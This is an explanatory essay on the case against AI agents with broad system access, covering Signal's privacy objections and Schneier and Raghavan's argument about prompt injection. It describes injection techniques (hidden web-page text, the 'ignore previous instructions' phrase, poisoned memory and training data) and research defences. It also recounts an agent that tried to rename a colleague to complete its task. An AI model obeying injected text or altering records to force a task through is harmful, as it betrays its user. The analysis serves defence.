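# The case against deploying AI agents with broad system access

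## AI agents, the access they need, and who objects

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task with several steps on someone's behalf. A chatbot can list the trains to Leeds, but an agent can also buy a ticket and enter the journey in a calendar. To do this it needs broad system access, meaning permission to read from and act in many apps, accounts and files at once. Since 2025 several security and privacy experts have argued that agents with this access are unsafe as companies now build them, and that patching individual flaws will not make them safe. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objects on privacy grounds. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who work on computer security and networks, argue that language models cannot verify what they read. Others reply that agents can do useful work at tolerable risk if their makers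 limit what they can reach. In 2026 Apple and Google built agent features into their phone operating systems, and Signal began to block them.

### How an agent works

People were slow to agree on what "agent" means. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found that people applied the word to everything from a single prompt and response to multi-step customer-support systems. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote down a short definition at a developer conference held by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". By September, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he had adopted nearly the same wording and stopped putting the word in scare quotes.

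A tool here is any software that the model can trigger, such as a web search, a mailbox or the buttons on a phone's screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The software around the model passes it this request along with a description of each available tool. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, which is text that names a tool (email search, say) and gives the words to search for. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input for its next pass. The model then writes another call, perhaps to open one of the messages it found, and the cycle continues until it produces a final answer.

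An AI agent's model chooses each step based on what the last tool returned. The agent can therefore handle tasks its developers did not foresee, but they cannot list in advance everything it will do. The model receives the user's request and a stranger's email in the same stream of text.

### How phones and computers keep apps apart

An operating system, such as Android, iOS or Windows, runs a device's apps and controls what they can access. Apps run above it, in what engineers call the application layer, and it normally prevents each app from reading the others' data. Signal's app, for instance, cannot read the calendar on the same phone. An app that needs access to anything else has to request it. On Android, as Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, the developer chooses from a fixed set of permissions and the user sees the choice when installing the app. Because most apps do one kind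 of thing, an outsider can examine the code and judge whether the app needs the access it requests. Security engineers call the underlying rule least privilege, which means that a program should have only the access its job requires.

Root access is the highest level of permission on a computer. A program that has it can read or change anything. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), Whittaker called it "the master key to your house". She added that she was using "root access" loosely, since not all agents technically have it. She means very deep access across many apps at once.

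Agents fit badly into a system of permissions fixed in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers keep track of their work. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could reach nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. Each request, often vaguely worded, has to be translated into permissions when it arrives. It is easier to grant broad access at the start, which generally lets the agent complete more tasks but gives up the protection of least privilege.

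### Three ways in

Siri AI and Gemini Intelligence come with the operating system. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June 2026 as an assistant that draws on the user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen and takes actions across apps. For example, if a friend texts about a potluck supper, the user can ask Siri what to bring and then add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri AI can also draw on personal data from other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search system. Apple says the models run either on the device or on servers that do not store personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) described the product as a conversational assistant and noted that Apple's rivals had already moved on to agents, but Whittaker counts it as an agent.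 The label matters less to the privacy dispute than Siri AI's ability to read from and act in several apps.

Google went further in letting an assistant act for the user. Its *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes Gemini finding a class syllabus in Gmail and then putting the required books in a shopping cart. Google first tuned this kind of automation on food and ride-hailing apps. Its *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes the permission this requires, which lets Gemini read and interact with the screens of other apps. Gemini opens the app in a virtual phone running on the real one and uses it in the background. The user can watch, interrupt or take over, and may have to enter a password or complete a purchase by hand.

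Reading the screen is important to both designs because it can work without cooperation from the company whose app is displayed. Thorin Klosowski's article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (2026), identifies screen reading as one way the Apple and Google features can read the contents of apps.

AI browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, have a model built in. The model typically appears in a sidebar next to the page, and an agent in the browser can click and type on the user's behalf. An office worker may be signed in to email, payroll and internal documents in the browser. In that case, an agent with access to this one app has access to most of what the worker uses for the job. MJ Kaufmann, an instructor at the training company O'Reilly Media, told TechNewsWorld that the sidebars can unintentionally capture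 whatever is visible in open tabs, including credentials and confidential documents.

An agent can also be an app that the user installs and gives broad permissions. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, names Meta's Muse as an agent of this type and says that many of them rely on a phone's accessibility settings. Those settings are for assistive software, such as a screen reader that speaks a page aloud to a blind person or a program that presses buttons for someone who cannot. The same broad access is useful to an agent, but Whittaker objects that the settings were never meant to be "a skeleton key" for AI.

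An app maker who wants to keep agents out therefore cannot do so through any single company. A switch from Apple for Siri AI does not block a browser agent on a laptop, or an agent to which the user has granted accessibility permissions.

### Encryption, integrity and prompt injection

End-to-end encryption makes a message readable only on the sender's and the recipient's devices. The sender's phone scrambles the message and the recipient's phone unscrambles it, so the company whose servers carry it cannot read it. Signal created a protocol for this that many other private messengers also use. The encryption protects the message only in transit, because the message has to appear on a screen as plain text for a person to read it.

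A system has integrity when nobody has improperly altered its data or what it does with that data. Copying a company's payroll file breaches the file's confidentiality, and wiping it takes away its availability. Changing one account number in the file, so that a salary goes elsewhere next month, breaches its integrity, and the file may still look normal. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, write that computer security has found ways to protect availability and confidentiality and now has to do the same for integrity. Checksums and digital signatures can show that a file has not changed since someone approved it, but not that a model has understood it correctly.

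In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model obeys it as if it were an instruction from its user. Willison identified this class of attack in 2022. In a harmless case, a person might ask an agent to summarise a lentil soup recipe from a web page whose owner has added a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI to write in rhyme. The person wouldn't see the line, but the model would read it and write the summary as a poem. Google warns users of harmful results such as orders placed without confirmation, changed delivery addresses and messages sent through an app's chat.

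An agent needs some of the instructions it picks up while working. For example, it learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation. An agent summarising a GitLab issue may discover that the issue depends on another and summarise both, which is probably what the user would want. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They also note that current agents have difficulty telling where an instruction came from, so a safe rule would be to ignore everything except the user's first message, but this would make many agents much less useful.

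### The critics and their interests

Whittaker runs Signal, which has a direct stake in the outcome because its appeal to users rests on privacy. She calls the agents in operating systems "an existential threat" to Signal. The app is made by a nonprofit foundation with no shareholders, but app makers can have reasons besides privacy for keeping outside software away from their data. In her interview with Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* in Geneva in July 2025, Whittaker pointed out that an agent asked to put together a playlist gets access to listening data that Spotify would prefer to keep from other companies.

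Raghavan and Schneier published their essay in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a professional magazine. Schneier is a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School and chief security technology officer of Inrupt, a company whose software lets people hold and control their own data. Raghavan is a professor of computer science at the University of Southern California and a distinguished engineer at Fastly, which delivers and protects web traffic for other businesses. Either firm could plausibly gain if customers spent more on checking where data comes from, but the essay doesn't recommend either firm's products.

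All three object to the architecture of agents rather than to particular bugs. A bug is a fault in one product, and the maker can fix it with a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* describes one such fault, which the security company Cato Networks named HashJack. An attacker adds malicious instructions to the address of a genuine website, and an AI browser follows them. A browser maker could respond by keeping that part of the address away from the model. An objection to the architecture is that the attacker can then put the instructions in a page or an email, which the agent has to read to be useful. Raghavan and Schneier write, "The vulnerability isn't a defect—it's the feature working correctly." Whittaker makes a similar objection about access, since the permissions that worry her are the ones that let an agent do its errands.

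Answering an objection to an agent's architecture would take a design that removes the cause of the problem, or good evidence that the damage stays small when the cause remains. A long list of bugs, whether repaired or new, does not settle it. People can also object to the architecture without opposing agents altogether. When Cukier asked Whittaker whether she disliked the whole endeavour or the way companies were building it, she eventually chose the latter, saying "it's an implementation concern".

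Two other calls for restraint are often cited alongside these but rest on different grounds. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, object mainly to autonomy. They rank systems on five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code beyond any limits set beforehand. The top level is the only one they say nobody should develop. In their view, privacy and security risks grow with each level, but an agent that chooses among tools supplied by its developers is one level below the top, so their call not to develop such systems doesn't cover it, however many apps it can read.

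In December 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers until they can manage the risks. Its analysts cited prompt injection, mistaken purchases, stolen credentials and the loss of sensitive data to cloud services, and said the browsers' default settings put convenience ahead of security. They also said that organisations with little tolerance for risk may have to keep the block for longer, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Javvad Malik, of the security-training company KnowBe4, told the magazine that blanket bans seldom last and that companies would do better to assess the AI service behind each browser.

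## Whittaker's argument that agents undo the privacy of apps

In the Geneva interview that Digital Watch transcribed, Whittaker built her case on the example of an agent that finds a restaurant, books a table and tells the user's friends. The agent needs access to the calendar to find a free evening, the browser or another search tool to look for a restaurant, and a payment card to make the booking. To settle the time with the friends, it also needs the contact list and the messages, including those on Signal if the friends talk there.

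People already grant most of these permissions to one app or another, but the agent holds all of them at once, so it can move information from any of these places to any other. It may also read far more than it uses. For example, a friend's message agreeing to 9 p.m. could be in the middle of a conversation about her divorce.

Whittaker had been making the argument since at least March 2025, when she gave a keynote interview at the SXSW festival, *A Conversation About Online Security and Confidentiality*. Apple has since demonstrated something close to her example. At its developer conference in June 2026, a presenter asked Siri for the World Cup schedule and then had it plan a party for one of the matches, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

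### Why encryption does not help

Once Signal displays the friend's reply on the user's phone, any software that can read the screen can read the reply without breaking Signal's encryption. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany in December 2025, Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy and global affairs, argued that an app's design cannot keep a message private if the operating system can capture it before encryption or after decryption. Whittaker repeated the point to Bloomberg at Davos the following month. As CyberInsider's *Signal President Warns AI Agents Are Making Encryption Irrelevant* summarised it, encryption is still mathematically sound, but agents bypass it.

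She calls this breaking the "blood-brain barrier", which in the body keeps most germs in the blood out of the brain. In her comparison, the barrier is the separation between the operating system and the application layer. Signal can make promises about privacy in the application layer because it controls its own app.

The separation was never as strong as the image suggests. An operating system draws every app's screen, so its maker could always have read what was there. Whittaker acknowledged this in the December talk, which Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup* transcribes. She said app developers have "no choice but to trust the OS", and that this was more or less safe for about 50 years because the operating system was a set of tools for developers and users. Agents give its maker a reason to collect and interpret what apps display. If she is right, the separation depended mostly on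 restraint by a few companies, and an app maker can't restore it alone.

A case from early 2026 shows how an agent can expose Signal messages without anyone breaking the encryption. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for Clawdbot, an open-source agent framework, on the public internet, some with no password. According to CyberInsider, one panel contained the credentials for linking a new device to its operator's Signal account, so anyone who found it could have read the messages. The operator had misconfigured the software, a mistake Apple or Google would be unlikely to make.

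### Pooled data and people who never agreed

In Geneva, Whittaker called a pool of data a honeypot. A thief who breaks into an agent may get messages and card details, not just the appointments stored in a calendar app. The agent can also reach data that companies keep from their competitors, such as the Spotify listening history she mentioned.

Some of this data then leaves the device. Whittaker said in the December talk that the most capable models were too large to run on a phone or laptop, so agents that use them have to send what they read to a company's servers. Signal's encryption is meant to stop any server from holding a readable message. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), by the privacy group anoni.net, points out that Siri AI users can't see on the screen whether a request has stayed on the phone.

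Getting consent is difficult even from the agent's own user. In Whittaker's example, an agent arranging a trip from Paris to Berlin might send hundreds of requests to a bank, an airline, a calendar and other services. Asking permission for each one would be as tiresome as cookie pop-ups, but if the agent asks only once at the start, users agree to actions they can't foresee. She compared this to letting in plumbers on the condition that they can copy the keys and bring in anyone they like.

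The user's friends haven't agreed to the agent's access. A friend may have chosen Signal to keep the conversation between the two of them, and she has no way of knowing that an agent on the other phone reads it too. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* that Whittaker had called agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data. In debates about encryption, a backdoor usually means a hidden way in, or one that a government has demanded. It is an unfair word for an agent that the user knowingly switched on, but it describes the friend's position quite well.

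### Errors that multiply

Whittaker also argued in December that agents are unreliable, which she said was a separate problem from security and privacy. She said that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 30-step task only 21% of the time. LeVasseur (2026), in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, an account of the talk, gives the figure as 21.4%. The figure comes from raising 0.95 to the 30th power. The same calculation gives about 60% for a 10-step task, an example not used in the talk.

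The result depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that failures are independent, and that a single failure ruins the task. The last assumption is often wrong for agents, because they see the result of each step before taking the next. An agent that picks the wrong date on a booking form can notice and go back. If it catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and it completes the 30-step task 74% of the time.

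As evidence, Whittaker cited a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which agents did office work in a simulated company. The best models failed 70% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the employee it was supposed to message, so it tried to rename another employee to match. Those models dated from 2025 or earlier. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and these can easily take more than 100 steps. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting each step right and never repaired its mistakes, it would finish a 100-step task about once in 170 attempts. Her figures are therefore far too pessimistic for the best agents at this kind of work.

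Programming is a forgiving test, though, because an agent can run the code, see that it fails and try again. The restaurant errand includes steps that nobody can undo, such as paying a deposit or messaging a friend. The reliability argument is strongest for those steps, and it supports asking the user to confirm them. It adds nothing to the privacy argument, since an agent that never made a mistake would still read the messages.

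### From Recall to the 2026 block

Signal first took action against Microsoft. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and turns them into searchable text on the computer. Tiwari gave the example of a user who asks Recall for the name of a restaurant that Alice mentioned. To answer, Recall must have kept a copy of the conversation, even if Signal encrypted it in transit.

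Security researchers protested, and Microsoft postponed the release to 2025. It also made Recall opt-in, required a face or fingerprint check and moved the database into a protected part of the system. Tiwari granted that these changes made it almost impossible to get the data from an encrypted computer that was switched off. But he said malicious software could still easily extract the data once the user had logged in and turned Recall on.

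Signal responded in 2025 by switching on a copy-protection setting in its Windows 11 app, the same kind that Netflix uses to stop people recording its shows. Tiwari said Microsoft's documentation offered developers no other way to keep Recall out, and he compared the fix to treating a bullet wound with a bandage. Users can't share their Signal window in a video call unless they turn the setting off. It also interferes with screen readers for blind people, which depend on the same access as Recall.

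On 20 November 2026 Signal extended the approach to phones. Whittaker announced that the app would prevent screenshots on iOS 27, and would block screen capture on Android when it detected an AI assistant attempting it. Both protections are on by default, and users can turn them off. She was open about the gaps:

- An agent might still retrieve Signal content from files already on the device.
- Signal could not offer the protection on macOS, because Apple gives developers no easy way to block agents there without badly damaging the app for its users.
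- Developers still need tools against agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse, that use a phone's accessibility settings.

The last gap may already matter, since Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, mentioned recent reports that Muse had got into Signal conversations. Microsoft and Google declined her request for comment on Signal's announcement, and Apple did not immediately respond.

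Whittaker made two demands of Apple, Google and Microsoft. The first is a developer opt-out, a setting that lets an app's maker, rather than its user, bar agents from the app's data. It would have to cover screen reading, files, notifications and the other routes to that data without degrading the app. The second is proper documentation of how agents get at app data, because Signal's engineers had spent months investigating this.

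### What the critics want and what Apple has granted

The opt-out was already part of the remedy in December 2025. The published summary by Tiwari and Whittaker lists four measures:

1. Operating systems should let developers mark an app as sensitive, and should keep agents out of such apps by default.
2. Users should be able to allow or refuse AI access app by app.
3. Companies should explain in plain language what data agents take, how they use it and how they protect it.
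4. Researchers should have encouragement and protection when they look for weaknesses in these systems.

On stage, Whittaker instead presented three measures that went further. She asked companies to stop "reckless deployment". She wanted agents kept out of any app whose developer had not opted in, and she wanted users to have a running log in plain language that would show, for instance, that an agent had read a budget spreadsheet or sent data to a particular server.

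The written and spoken versions of the proposal differ most over apps whose developers do nothing. Under the written version, agents could read an app unless its developer marked it as sensitive, while under the spoken one they would need the developer's permission first. The stricter rule would help small developers who miss a change in an operating system. Whittaker said Signal might have been slower to notice Recall if it had not already been watching for such features. But the rule would also let a shop or a music service block an agent that its customers want to use, for purely commercial reasons.

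Apple has granted the second item on the written list, at least for Siri. When Siri AI arrived on iPhones in September 2026, Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, wrote that the new version was more useful but had deeper access. Neither users nor developers could then stop Siri from reading a particular app's screen, according to anoni.net's summary of the article. In October, Apple added a setting called Excluded Apps in iOS 27.2. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed it as something the Electronic Frontier Foundation had campaigned for. A user who adds Signal to Excluded Apps can no longer ask Siri about anything on the Signal screen.

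This falls short of Whittaker's demand because each user has to find the setting and add the app, and Signal can't do it for them. Android users have less control. Signal doesn't support Gemini's direct connection to apps, but Gemini can still read notifications and the screen if the user allows it. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* reports that people can turn off notification or screen access only for all apps at once, and that turning off notification access also disables basic features such as timers. Whittaker nonetheless wrote in November that she was "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple were in talks with Signal.

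Apple itself has warned about broad access when the agents belong to competitors. In June 2026 it announced that it would not release Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union with iOS 27. In a statement quoted in *No Siri AI in EU* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes large platforms open up to rivals. It said regulators read the law as requiring Apple to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device. Apple has an obvious commercial interest in keeping other assistants off the iPhone. Even so, it concedes that such access is dangerous for some companies to have, so it has to argue that Apple can be trusted with it.

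### Replies to the argument

Apple responds to the worry about servers with Private Cloud Compute, a server system that neither stores users' data nor exposes it to the company, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Hindi (2026), in *How private can Apple’s new Siri really be?*, adds that outside researchers can inspect the system. Private Cloud Compute is a form of confidential computing, in which a server's hardware and software prevent even the company that runs the server from accessing data while it is being processed.

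Whittaker replied in November that confidential computing is "not a complete solution", because the provider still decides how far the privacy guarantee extends. Outside inspection weakens that objection somewhat, since it makes it harder for Apple to break its promise unnoticed. She had made a better objection in December, that an agent with access to data in a secure enclave can still leak it. Even if Private Cloud Compute works perfectly and nobody at Apple can see the friend's message, the agent has read it and could repeat it in an email to someone else, by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

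Another reply is that people can choose whether to use these features. *Signal’s president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet’s security* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meta defends the AI in its messaging apps this way, saying that the features run only when users engage with them and that its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it. Whittaker told Nolan that no one wants AI in a messaging app, but Nolan found some interest in translation and summaries. Signal accepts user choice up to a point, since it lets people turn off its block. The reply works well for an assistant that sees only what someone deliberately sends it, but less well for an agent that reads whatever is on the screen. It also doesn't address the other person in the conversation, who may not have chosen to use the feature.

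Even before AI agents, messaging apps could not fully protect people from what their contacts did with their messages. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, summarise and send messages in Apple's Messages app. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family*, Martin Shelton pointed out that contacts could just as easily take screenshots of a conversation, on Signal or any other messenger, and store them online. He thought AI amplified the old problem of whether the person at the other end will respect your privacy.

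Shelton is right that encryption can't protect a message from its recipient. But a recipient who takes a screenshot has chosen to keep that message, while one who asks an assistant which evening suits everyone may not realise that they are sharing the conversation at all. Default settings matter more in that case. Signal's block is on by default, so it also works on the recipient's phone unless they have turned it off, whereas Apple's exclusion list protects only a phone on which someone has filled it in.

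### How far Whittaker goes

Whittaker told Cukier in Geneva that agentic AI was partly "a marketing play" by companies that need a product to pay for very expensive models, but she then said her objection was "an implementation concern". She acknowledged that agentic AI sometimes worked all right for customer support and other jobs with a clearly defined goal. She asked for developer opt-outs, agent software that outside researchers could examine, and mathematical proof that critical components behave as intended before governments and armed forces rely on them.

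Five months later she sounded less confident that better engineering would be enough. She told the congress that none of the proposed remedies, including her own, dealt with the core issues, which she called "fundamental". An agent needs a great deal of data and has to act without asking each time. She said a company could confine an agent to email, but it would then be much less than the robot butler in the advertisements.

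The two statements are compatible if she objects only to general-purpose agents that can reach everything, not to every program that uses a model to carry out a task. "Should not be deployed" is therefore too broad a label for her position. She wants companies to stop building agents into operating systems the way they do now, but her demands of November 2026 would leave Siri AI and Gemini on the market as long as apps could keep them out and developers could find out how they work. Cukier had suggested such an arrangement in Geneva, in which people would use agents elsewhere but read and type their own messages on Signal. The agent could still find the restaurant and book the table, but the user would have to message the friends.

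## Schneier and Raghavan's argument that agents cannot trust what they read

Whittaker's arrangement would keep an agent out of Signal, but the agent would still have to read restaurant websites to book a table. Anyone can put text on a website, and Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. Their objection would apply even if everyone whose messages the agent read had consented to its reading them.

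Schneier and Raghavan start from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of repeated decision-making against an adversary. US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed it for fighter pilots. A pilot spots another aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it, then looks again. The pilot who completes the loop faster can act on the current situation while the opponent is still reacting to the previous one.

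In Boyd's model, the pilot can largely trust his eyes and instruments. An enemy could jam a radar or build an aircraft that barely showed up on one, but doing so meant overcoming physical constraints. Those constraints don't protect text, and Raghavan and Schneier point out that an agent must read untrusted text to be useful. An attacker who writes what the agent reads doesn't need to be faster than the agent. The agent's speed may even help the attacker, since a faster loop leaves less time for checking.

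### What can go wrong at each stage

When an agent observes, an attacker can tamper with its input, for instance by planting a prompt injection in an email. The agent orients itself using the model's general picture of the world, which comes from training. Someone who slips material into the training data can distort that picture months before deployment, and can make the distortion appear only when the model meets a particular phrase. Decisions go wrong if someone has trained the model to prefer malicious sources, or if its training rewarded the wrong behaviour. To act, the agent uses tools it knows only by their descriptions. It can check that a tool call has the right form, but not that the tool matches its description.

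Prompt injection is a more pressing danger than poisoning a model's training data. Anyone who can send an email can try an injection, whereas poisoning takes planning and some luck.

False information that an agent saves to memory can affect its later decisions. Suppose a hotel's web page contains a hidden line telling AI agents that the user prefers this hotel. An agent that saves the line as a preference may book the same hotel next spring without visiting the page again. If it summarises its history to save space, the summary may include the planted line. Wiping the history would remove the line, but it would also remove everything else the agent had learned about the user's plans.

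### One stream of text

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence includes the user's request, the hotel's page and the agent's own notes. Raghavan and Schneier's central claim is that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges", so nothing in the sequence shows that the user may give orders but the hotel may not.

Schneier and Raghavan reject the obvious fixes. A developer can put special marks around the web page, but an attacker can type the same marks. The developer can tell the model that the user outranks the page, but the attacker can then claim to be the user. A second model added to check the first can also be fooled. A filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would also remove legitimate ones. In their view, the weakness can't be separated from the model's ability to follow instructions in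 ordinary language, which is what makes it useful.

In May 2024, Schneier compared the problem to the old telephone system, in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*. Telephone exchanges took their control signals as tones on the same line as callers' voices, so people who could reproduce the tones made free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Schneier expected only piecemeal defences for language models, because people want the data a model reads to change what it does.

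### The security trilemma

Raghavan and Schneier conclude that an agent can have only two of three properties: fast, smart and secure. They call this the security trilemma.

- A fast and smart agent handles varied tasks quickly but can't verify what it reads.
- A smart and secure agent is slow, because something has to check all its input and they don't think another AI can do it.
- A secure and fast agent uses a model with deliberately limited abilities, such as one that can only sort invoices into folders.

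Schneier and Raghavan assert the trilemma without deriving it, and by January 2026 they wrote only that we are "probably" faced with one. They also treat each property as all or nothing. A user who approves a single payment at the end of an errand loses only a few seconds of the time a fast agent saves. How much security slows an agent depends on how many steps need a check, and they don't estimate that.

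### Integrity and meaning

In Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity*, a 2025 blog essay, Schneier uses integrity to mean that data should be correct from the time it is collected, through every later use, until it is deleted. Under this definition, honest mistakes count as failures as well as tampering. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), his example at the RSAC security conference in March 2026 was the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled Windows machines worldwide in July 2024 with no attacker involved.

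Raghavan and Schneier argue that agents need semantic integrity, which means assurance that the system has interpreted its input correctly as well as received it intact. Checksums and digital signatures can't provide this because they check a file against an original, and there is no original to check an interpretation against. For example, a supplier's genuine, signed email might include a forwarded message with a planted instruction. The checksum would match and the signature would be valid, but the agent might still obey the instruction.

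The essay doesn't specify what would count as success. An employer can't verify that a human assistant has understood an email either, except by asking questions and watching what the assistant does. Semantic integrity is probably too strict a condition for deploying agents. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier left open whether anyone can build a network with integrity in the broad sense.

### The drive-through window

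*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan on Schneier on Security, considers how people handle the untrusted speech they hear every day. In its example, a drive-through customer orders a burger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer, and the worker refuses.

Schneier and Raghavan credit people with several layers of defence. Instinct gives people a rough sense of what is normal and makes them careful about losses they can't reverse. They learn whom to trust by dealing with others. Their employers add procedures, including when to call a manager. People also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and reconsider when something seems wrong. A language model tends to answer when a worker would ask the boss. They mention a Taco Bell ordering system that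 reportedly crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water.

But Schneier and Raghavan themselves trace much of this difference to causes other than architecture. They describe overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and the missing reflex as an engineering deficiency. A company could work on all of these without changing how a model reads text. Only the fact that a model reads everything as a single stream of tokens supports the claim that the problem lies in the design.

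Human judgment also fails. Schneier and Raghavan describe a scammer who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. In *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues*, hiblick (2026) uses such cases to reply that prompt injection is an old problem in a new setting. Hackers have always been able to talk people into obeying instructions they should have ignored, for example by playing a recording of a screaming baby during a support call.

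The comparison is limited because a con artist usually works on one person at a time, and a failed attempt may put that person's colleagues on guard. An attacker can try thousands of wordings on a model in private, then send the one that works to everybody who uses it. Employers also don't rely on workers' judgment alone. The worker at the window probably can't open the safe. hiblick wants software to follow least privilege in the same way, but warns that even this "won't be sufficient". The reply is therefore a poor defence of broad system access, which gives an agent far more authority than most tasks need.

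### Attempts to mark what carries authority

The statement that no mechanism exists was too strong even in October 2025. Developers already wrapped each part of a model's input in tags identifying its source as the user, a tool or something else. But models don't reliably go by the tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. If a sentence on a web page reads like a user's request, a model may give it a user's authority despite the tag.

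Other researchers have built the label into the model, where an attacker can't type it. A model first converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" normally gets the same numbers whether the user or a stranger wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), which appeared seven months before the OODA essay, changes the numbers for every data token by taking them in pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual numbers. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary tasks, with no attacks among the examples.

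The researchers tested ASIDE by placing an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it obeyed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. Models with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than ordinary models given tags and a written explanation of which text was data. On four tests of injections hidden in data, the average success rate of attacks fell by between a fifth (from 45% to 36%) and two-thirds (from 14.7% to 4.9%). The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, and each test was a single exchange rather than a long task.

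One result from ASIDE suggests that recognising the source of text is only part of the problem. A simple classifier could use an ASIDE model's embeddings to tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy. The embeddings therefore contained the information needed to separate the two, but the model still sometimes followed instructions in the data.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, therefore restricted what untrusted text can influence. The application labels each token as coming from the operator, the model itself, the user or other trusted material, or an untrusted source. A penalty in attention, the calculation that sets how strongly each token influences the processing of others, then weakens the effect of untrusted tokens on the user's text and the model's own. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, almost no attacks from four sets of test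 injections succeeded. The defence also held up against attackers who could inspect the model's inner workings and tune their attacks accordingly.

Their training examples, however, labelled only the planted instruction as untrusted and the document around it as trusted. A real application can detect that an email came from outside, but not which sentence in it is the attack. Labelling the whole email as untrusted would weaken the model's attention to all of it, which is a serious drawback if the user wants a summary.

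There is also a mathematical limit. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that models which process instructions and data through the same internal representations can't guarantee perfect prevention. Part of the proof considers an ideal observer who sees a piece of the model's internal state and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

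error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of internal states, and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The observer can always be right only if there is no overlap. Ordinary embeddings overlap, since words such as "you" and "should" appear in both kinds of text. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the distributions also overlap in a model's deeper layers.

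Their theorem does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, put hard barriers inside attention, or leave decisions about tools to software outside the model. It also rules out only perfect resistance to attacks, so a model that fell for one attack in a million would be consistent with the theorem and might be safe enough for many jobs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, goes further with an unproven conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past attempts to separate instructions from data inside a model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still listed separating the two as an open problem in June.

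Ways to mark privileges therefore exist and do reduce attacks, but the successes so far come from small models whose text arrived correctly labelled.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

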